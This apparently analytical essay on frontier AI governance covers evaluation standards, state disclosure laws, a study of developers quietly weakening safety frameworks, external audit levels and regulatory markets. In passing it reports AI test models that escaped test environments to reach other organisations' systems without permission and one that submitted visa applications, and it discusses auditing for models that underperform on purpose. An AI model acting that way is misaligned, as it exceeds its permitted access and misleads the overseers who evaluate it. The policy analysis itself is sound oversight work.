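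NIST has also been publishing more practical guidance under its own name. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until March 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another draft, from August, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. The resulting tests should fit each use but will be harder to compare. NIST can revise these documents without asking SC 42, so they could in principle serve as the annex to a stable international standard. However, the outline limits the standard's binding references to existing ISO documents, so the standard could not make NIST's guidance mandatory.

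The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supported the outline but asked for several changes, mainly separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models. It contrasted these models with a system that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, whose inputs, outputs and risks are well understood. Nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do, so evaluators also need to work out how someone might misuse it. The Forum also wanted the standard to distinguish a model from the finished system that contains it, separate tests during development from tests of conformity, and involve specialists such as virologists.

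Most of this is sensible. The Forum also recommended that the separate guidance draw on its own technical reports, which reflect a consensus among its member companies. NIST should use them, since the companies have the most experience with such tests, but it would also need other sources if the standard is to do more than record what developers already do.

The request about marginal risk is more questionable. The Forum wants evaluators to consider, in many cases, how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available tools. This makes sense if those tools are search engines, but if they include rival AI models, the baseline rises with every release. Suppose five models appear in succession, and each raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by two percentage points over the one before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only two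 points, while the total increase is ten. A requirement that uses marginal risk should therefore fix the baseline, for example at what people could do without AI.

### What the institutes agreed on

The government institutes could also supply tests for an annex. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. The institutes agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. A benchmark can compare models without one, but a legal threshold needs a risk model to justify setting the line at 9 networks rather than 19.

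The guidance that followed in July is much more detailed, but it covers only automated tests, mainly of what models can do. It leaves out red-team exercises, tests of agents, studies of human uplift and the interpretation of results. The cyberattack requirement above would depend mostly on these. The institutes plan to work on agents next.

They would also have to decide who may change a shared test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the network's three published joint tests also ran the models. The paper distinguishes authority over the rules of an evaluation, such as how to score it, from authority over its content, such as individual tasks. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling results to writing ten fraud tasks for the third test, but the paper found no record of Kenya running a model.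 An institute that doesn't run the models can contribute tasks to an annex, but it has to trust others to tell it whether a new version works.

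## Disclosure requirements and how changes are tracked

A disclosure requirement has to specify what the developer must reveal, to whom, when, in what form, and what it may withhold, because people who did not run a test know only what the testers tell them. A duty to "publish safety results" leaves most of this open, so a developer could comply by waiting a year after release and publishing one sentence. A better duty would require the developer to post the score, the number of attempts and the exact model version on its website by the day of release, in a fixed format, and would let it withhold only the test questions.

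How much a developer can safely reveal depends on who receives it. Public disclosure lets customers, journalists and rivals criticise a developer, but it has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. A regulator can receive more and can seek penalties, but everyone else has to trust it to read what it receives. An auditor needs the most, including internal records and often access to the model, because its job is to check whether what the developer told the public and the regulator is true. California and New York rely on disclosure to the public and the regulator, while Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits.

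### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A California Assembly analysis describes it as "very light-touch". Its main disclosure duties are in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code (Public.Law). New York's RAISE Act copies most of them and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's Code of Practice, which independent chairs drafted, applies to the developers that signed it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the Code's rules on changing a safety framework.

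| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it | Publish it | Give it to the AI Office; publish a summary where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Changes to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Send the update to the AI Office within five business days, with a change log saying how and why |
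| Report on a new model | Publish it by release, with summaries of risk assessments | Publish it by release, with summaries of risk assessments | Give it to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Serious incidents | Tell the state within 15 days | Tell the state within 72 hours | Tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who may update these duties | The Legislature | The Legislature; a state office may add reporting and publication duties | The AI Office proposes changes; each signatory decides whether to accept them |

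Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical, but the wording differs slightly. California asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), the bill that became the final RAISE Act, asks for a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state has to agree to it.

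Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have much less to disclose. Their report on a new model needs only a website address, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the intended uses and any restrictions on use, so readers can't judge from the required information how dangerous the model is.

New York's public will not see the incident reports either, because the bill exempts them from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028 the state will produce an annual summary without names. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

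### Who can change the duties

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine whom the state's law covers. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. It must also take account of input from stakeholders, including academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The list does not mention civil society groups, although it does not exclude them.

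The department's recommendations do not bind the Legislature, and the department has no duty to review what developers disclose. In its annual report, it could recommend counting a smaller model as a frontier model, but the report does not cover whether developers should disclose the number of attempts behind a test score.

New York could probably require developers to report the number of attempts without a new statute, because the RAISE Act authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The bill's examples include information gathered after an incident and the transmission of frameworks to the office. The office would need staff who know what to ask for, and it got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul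 announces*, 2026). Registration for developers opened on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

If a large developer breaks its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer can avoid these fines by following its framework or by weakening it first, so the public needs to know when a framework changes.

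### What *Silent Revision* found

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how much readers can learn about these changes from the developers themselves. The collection contains 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a developer replaced without assigning a new version number. Zhu traced the changes between twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had published at least two labelled versions: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.

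Zhu listed every commitment in the older version, meaning any statement that the developer will, intends to or may do something, and looked for its counterpart in the newer one. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the developer was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

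xAI published no account of its four revisions. In the eight other pairs, Zhu found 392 material changes:

- The developers' accounts identified 140 of them (36%).
- For 134 (34%), the account mentioned the commitment or its general subject, but not what had changed or in which direction.
- For 118 (30%), the account gave no indication at all.

The study's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In the new version, it replaced the number and dates with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced its commitment to continue enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and did not include this among the twelve items in its change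 log. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It wrote in its change log that it was "adjusting" the schedule to match regulatory obligations, which suggests that a legal minimum can lead a developer to do less.

Some developers were open about major changes. Meta stated in its change log that it had changed its response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

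Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to slightly less than half, so the study does not show that frameworks became weaker overall. However, some additions may matter very little, and a dozen new procedures would not make up for a lost promise to pause development.

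Zhu also found that accounts omitted or only vaguely mentioned 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap comes almost entirely from vague mentions. If these count as disclosure, the rates fall to 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers seem to describe weakenings vaguely more often than they omit them, though Zhu does not infer that they do so deliberately.

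The main weakness of the study is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and ran the reliability checks, although 165 of the 392 changes come from Anthropic's own framework. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement scores on how well developers had announced the changes were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial. On this sample, the two models' coding gave headline figures of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's, so the broad finding is more reliable than the coding of any single change.

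The headline figure also falls to 49% when sections of a framework are counted instead of individual commitments. Zhu had no figures for regulated documents in other industries, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually opaque.

### What a version-control duty should contain

California's duty to justify a material modification lets a developer explain a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. A change log that says "how and why" can be equally vague. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Along with the other problems in the study, this points to a duty with four parts:

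- **Dated versions.** Every new text should have its own number and date, and old texts should stay online. Developers in Zhu's collection replaced nine files without changing the version label. One of them, from Meta, contained two material changes. Anthropic withdrew three versions of a related compliance document, so readers can see its change log but cannot check it.
- **A change log with a marked-up copy.** The log should identify each material change, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and show where any relocated commitment went. The marked-up copy lets readers check for omissions. It is not enough alone. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic had published such a copy, and it showed all five material changes but did not make the direction of two of them clear.
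- **Reasons.** The developer should explain each weakening separately, because a good reason for changing a biological threshold may have nothing to do with a change to outside testing.
- **Notice.** Developers should announce a weakening before it takes effect, perhaps by 30 days. California and New York allow them to publish up to 30 days afterwards, so a developer could lower a threshold and release a model before anyone outside knew.

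Changes that strengthen a framework should take effect at once, since a waiting period would only delay better protection. Each report on a new model should name the framework version the developer applied. Developers and regulators will sometimes disagree about which changes are material, a term SB 53 does not define, and the marked-up copy makes those disagreements visible.

New York's office could probably impose most of this by rule. California would need an amendment. Strictly speaking, the EU Code would too, but the AI Office already receives every update from signatories, so its staff could compare the versions themselves.

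### Scoring the frameworks

A framework's initial quality has to be assessed separately from later changes to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs itself, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% for moderate coverage with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with tentative wording such as "we may consider" scoring lower than "we will".

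Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company scored more than 10% for looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a more useful comparison may be with the 54% that a company would score if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion. Much of the gap therefore consists of commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

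Scoring required a lot of judgement. One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team discussed them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores consistent with each other, but another team might distinguish "partially" from "moderately" addressed differently. If the criteria had equal weight and a stricter reader marked a quarter of them down from 50% to 25%, a company would lose about six points, enough to move G42 from third place to a tie with Microsoft and Amazon. The order in the middle of the table therefore means little, but a different scorer would not plausibly put Cohere level with Anthropic.

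Rankings also depend on what the scorers read. Another index, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it considered evidence beyond the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed only whether a company had made a commitment, not whether its thresholds were sensible or whether it kept the commitment. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. They disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so readers can check G42's result. The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed.

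### Templates and box-ticking

Stelling and colleagues had to read more than 100 pages of frameworks with different terms and structures, and they wrote over 100,000 words to explain their scores. A standard template would make comparison much easier. For each dangerous capability, every developer could state the model version, the tools and number of attempts, the threshold, the score with its margin of error, and who checked the result. The list of findings in New York's bill calls for "standardized" disclosures, but both states let developers choose the format and include the report in a larger document.

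Developers could learn to fill in the template's boxes without revealing much. A "yes" in the box for outside testing would not show whether the testers had three days or three months. Developers could also mark every small edit to a framework and leave readers to find the important ones, a risk Zhu acknowledges. If the template lists only familiar risks, such as biological and cyber risks, developers have little reason to report unfamiliar ones.

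Drafters can reduce these problems by asking for quantities instead of yes-or-no answers, and by requiring developers to describe any serious risk that the template omits. They should also review the template on a schedule, since developers may all start giving the same stock answer to a question that was once informative. Regulators would still have to check some completed templates against the underlying records, because detailed answers can also be false.

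### When the evidence has to stay secret

Other laboratories need the test materials to reproduce a safety result. When a test measures whether a model helps people make biological weapons, publishing the materials could help people who want to build such weapons, but withholding them means errors may go unnoticed.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that a safety claim should be only as strong as the evidence others can examine. They propose the rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list each safety claim, describe exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and choose how to disclose the evidence:

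- **Public:** authors release everything needed to repeat the test, and the claim receives full weight.
- **Controlled:** a confidential panel examines material that would be dangerous to publish, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions. The claim can still be strong, but with qualifications.
- **Restricted:** authors cannot show the evidence even to the panel. They may mention the claim as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

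In the paper's invented example, a model's refusal rate on a public set of dangerous questions rises from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. A claim that the model gives limited help with weapons is based on 2,400 private questions, so it goes to the panel. The example also includes a report that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation in incidents. Outsiders can't examine those records, so the finding counts only as context.

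One objection is that developers could publish their claims elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, but this is not very convincing, since companies already make many of their most important safety claims in their own reports. A legal requirement would cover those reports too.

Another objection is that confidential reviewers might leak the material or favour the developers. The proposed safeguards include logs of who has seen what, fixed terms, and a panel of academics and government-institute staff who have not worked with the developer in the previous five years. The five-year rule could exclude most of the people who understand a new test. The pilot would also review at most five papers per conference cycle, so a regulator could start with the few claims on which a release decision depends.

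Critics also point out that repeating a test does not show how a model will behave in ordinary use. This limitation is the reason for requiring a statement of the test conditions. A harder case is a developer that has good evidence but is right not to show it to anyone. Narrowing its claim would understate what it knows. But readers cannot distinguish this developer from one with poor evidence, so the narrower claim more fairly describes what they can rely on.

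SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not make this adjustment. Both let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Even with these redactions, it can announce that the model is below its danger threshold. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements, but this does not stop a developer from making a true claim that nobody can check.

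In the United States, a ban on such claims would probably face a free-speech challenge, and a label would be easier to defend. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest marking papers as publicly reproducible, confidentially reviewed or restricted. A state could require similar labels beside each safety claim in a developer's report, so that "below the threshold" would appear next to a statement that no outsider had examined the evidence.

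## External auditors and the standards they audit against

People use the word "audit" both when an outside examiner reruns one test in an afternoon and when an examiner spends years inside a company. A developer can therefore get credit for a thorough audit when it has only paid for a superficial check.

### How deep an outside check can go

A developer might report that its model broke into 6 of the 30 simulated networks in NetBreach, the invented cyber test whose threshold was 9. The simplest check is for another laboratory to run the same test on the same model. This could expose a scoring error or a made-up result, but the laboratory's count may differ from 6 by chance. A model with a 20% chance of breaking into each network averages 6, yet it reaches 9 or more in about 13% of runs. Repeating the test also doesn't check for attacks that NetBreach leaves out.

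Independent testers choose the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts, so they can look for attacks the developer didn't think of. They still depend on the developer for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's way of admitting independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

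Reviewers of a risk report examine the developer's whole argument, from the test scores and safeguards to the conclusion that the model is safe to release. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. A reviewer may find that the conclusion doesn't follow even though every score is correct. But unless she can see the underlying records, she has to accept the developer's account of the facts.

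A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its duties. Auditors sample records and interview staff to find out whether the company ran its tests before release, whether the right executive approved the release, and whether incidents were reported on time. Because auditors might never use the model, even a thorough audit can reveal less about the model's hacking ability than a week of independent testing.

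Continuing audits combine all of this work and carry on after the first report. The auditors keep access to non-public information and follow training runs and releases as they happen.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit research institute, and his co-authors come from universities, testing organisations and companies. They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. These audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

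Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead. A company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a stronger internal model with fewer restrictions. A model that passed its test may become more dangerous when the developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Safe components may also be unsafe together. Good security on the public service won't help if someone can steal the model from the training cluster.

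The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What auditors can find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
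| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use; full safety documents; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system; collusion among several parties |
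| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The most important difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by rerunning some of the company's internal tests and checking that the model they examined is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments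 began soon.

A high assurance level means that auditors are confident in their conclusions, which could be that a company's safeguards are poor. A low level is easier to misread. Auditors might query a model for three weeks and find no evidence that it can help with new kinds of cyberattack, and a headline writer could easily present that as a finding that it can't.

Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Still, a $1 million audit would cost a developer at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold only 0.2% of its revenue. Developers probably have more reason to worry about protecting their secrets than about the cost. Auditors could work on company premises or on monitored laptops, much as teams do when one company considers buying another. Software also exists that lets evaluators test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material,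 but Anthropic and the UK's AI institute had tried it only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The proposal would have auditors treat a company's refusal to give access without a good reason as evidence against the company. It would also make a certificate lapse when the model, its safety settings or the way people can use it changes materially. Auditors would still need to agree on what counts as a material change.

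### Illinois and its missing criteria

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Each year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the Act and assess its internal controls. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary, and to send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

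The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for how accountants audit financial statements, covering matters such as independence, planning and sufficient evidence. Separate accounting principles determine what the statements should contain.

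The rules for AI auditors are spread across several standards. The accountants' association, the AICPA, has attestation standards for subjects other than financial statements. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, covers evaluators' access, independence and conflicts of interest. An Illinois auditor could reasonably combine all three, though a court or the attorney general may eventually have to decide whether the legislature intended that.

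Frontier AI auditing mostly lacks an equivalent of accounting principles. Brundage and colleagues say that it has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria. The auditor will therefore have to use the Act and the developer's own safety framework, which the Act requires the developer to follow. The median framework that Stelling and colleagues scored received 18%, and a developer could comply perfectly with one that weak. The developer could also weaken its framework first, as in California and New York.

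The accountants' standards may help here, perhaps in a way the legislature didn't intend. Under the attestation rules, an accountant should accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and measurable. A promise that the company "may consider" pausing development fails this test, because no conduct would break it. If auditors in Illinois apply the rule strictly, they could refuse to give an opinion on such promises, and developers would have to write more precise ones. But a developer can choose a less demanding auditor, and Levi and colleagues mention no licence or accreditation that the auditor must hold.

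The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a missing audit counts as a violation. The maximum first fine is about the price of an AAL-2 audit. It would do little to deter a rich company with something serious to hide, though the publicity might deter it.

### Auditors first, standards a month later

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar problem on a much shorter schedule. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

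The accord gave no dates. In December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the following deadlines, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

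An auditor who starts work on 31 December will have a roadmap but may not yet have standards to apply. Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, so the board committees will probably have to rely on the internal teams' accounts when they meet in January. The companies have not set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The companies will write the standards. Each has promised to adopt its own minimum internal standards, and Mascellino reports that the six also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These commitments give researchers, civil society and the auditors no vote. Auditors can hardly use the government's own framework for vetting models, because the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

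A company short of time might ask its new auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns about this conflict in a commentary on the accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai observes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits.

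Auditors who are hired early can learn how the company works and can say in January which of its draft standards are too vague to audit. They could do this without writing the standards, as long as the company publishes their comments and its replies. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, which includes third-party audits. It found that the proposal's obligations have to be met in sequence and have prerequisites, but the proposal lists them without stating those prerequisites.

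If a company breaks the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Rivals have an interest in exposing one another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's companies, and all six would suffer if a scandal led to stricter laws.

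The administration's AI task force has since put some pressure on the companies. It told them to report incidents, and *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The incident behind the task force's first action involved an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Such a warning may well work while the White House is paying attention, but an auditor can't predict from it what will happen if she reports that a company has broken its own standards.

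### Who checks the auditor

Most people who read an audit opinion can't check it, so they rely on a chain of trust. An auditor examines the developer's claim, an accreditor examines the auditor's competence and independence, and a government recognises the accreditor or does the accrediting itself. This chain already exists for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, where accreditation bodies assess the certifiers and can withdraw their accreditation.

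Frontier safety audits have only parts of the chain. In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a developer that hires an unqualified auditor, but by then the audit is over. Under the accord, readers have to trust the developer's choice of auditor. An accreditor would also need its own technical knowledge. Otherwise, it could confirm that an auditor has a written procedure for detecting models that underperform on purpose, but not that the procedure works.

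California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a public state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers third-party verification organisations. CIO Dive quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who called the bills a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. A registry makes it easier to find auditors and to notice one that keeps approving companies whose models later cause trouble. It won't show that an auditor is competent unless the state tests applicants or inspects their audits, and customers may mistake registration for approval.

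Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic auditing, proposed a more complete arrangement in 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an independent oversight board would certify auditors, set audit standards and supervise audits, while a regulator would arrange access to company data. Incidents reported to a national system would help determine which audits to do first. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend accreditation with several tiers and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

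### Who chooses and pays

The audited company normally chooses and pays its auditor. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls such work a second-party audit, even when an outside firm does it. By this definition, the audits under the accord and those in Illinois will be second-party audits. Most contracts prohibit paying the auditor more for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

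Some other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. These limits would be hard to apply to frontier AI. If one firm audited all six signatories of the accord for equal fees and had no other clients, each would provide about 17% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client. The second option seems better, since a firm that can afford to lose a frontier client will find it easier to criticise one.

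Personal interests are also hard to avoid. Many experts own shares in frontier companies, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, and would require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left the company could take a narrow technical job on the audit but couldn't lead it. They also want audits at AAL-3 and above to be paid for by a source other than the audited company, and they want progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

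With pooled funding, developers would not pay their auditors directly. For example, six developers could each pay $1.5 million a year into a fund, and a public body could spend the $9 million on auditors. Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315, but the legislature would have to extend these fees to cover audits. The public body would also have to assign the auditors, because they would still compete to please developers if each developer chose its own.

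Good evidence for this combination comes from outside AI. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested it on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in the comparison group chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central pool, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also much easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive.

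A public body that assigns auditors may choose badly if it doesn't understand the work, and a developer may fear that an assigned auditor will pass its secrets to a rival. One reasonable compromise would be to let each developer reject one proposed auditor without giving a reason. The developer would then have to accept the next one unless it could show a specific conflict.

### Regulatory markets

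Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but may choose which. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments can't keep up with the technology and that companies that regulate themselves have a conflict of interest. Private regulators, they argue, would have a reason to invest in better methods, because finding a cheaper way to reach the required outcomes would win them customers.

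A more recent version, Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, argues that governments lack technical knowledge and companies lack the democratic authority to decide what risks the public should accept. It proposes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private verifiers that compete for government licences. The government would specify outcomes on matters such as biological risk, child safety and autonomous replication (a model copying itself without human help). The IVOs, rather than the developers, would design and run the tests. The government could revoke a licence if an IVO's plan proved misleading, its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete.

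Developers would have reasons to submit to verification even if no law required it. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer verified by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) had taken reasonable care, unless its opponent proved otherwise. Insurers could charge verified developers less, and government buyers could require verification. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes the IVO model.

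The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes. This seems achievable for self-harm or fraud, which are common enough to count, although it is often hard to show that an AI model caused them. Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way. If a government wanted the yearly chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 1,000 for each developer, it would need about 3,000 developer-years without one to be 95% confident that the chance was that low. Six developers would take 500 years to accumulate that many. A careless verifier that allowed a yearly risk of 5% would still have a 60% chance of getting through ten developer-years without a catastrophe.

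The government would therefore have to use substitutes, such as test scores or near misses. But choosing a good substitute for biological risk requires much of the technical knowledge that Hadfield and Clark say governments lack. Near misses are more promising. Anthropic, for instance, has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. If the government counts such cases, though, a strict verifier will appear worse than a lax one because it will find more of them.

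Critics also object that private regulators would compete by being lenient. A developer that can choose between two licensed verifiers has reason to prefer the less strict one, especially if both provide the same protection in court. Hadfield and Freedman rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. Whether the threat works depends on how likely a lenient verifier is to lose its licence. If a licence is worth $50 million to a verifier and leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year, leniency is profitable whenever the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 4%. A government may also hesitate to revoke a licence when only two or three firms can do the work.

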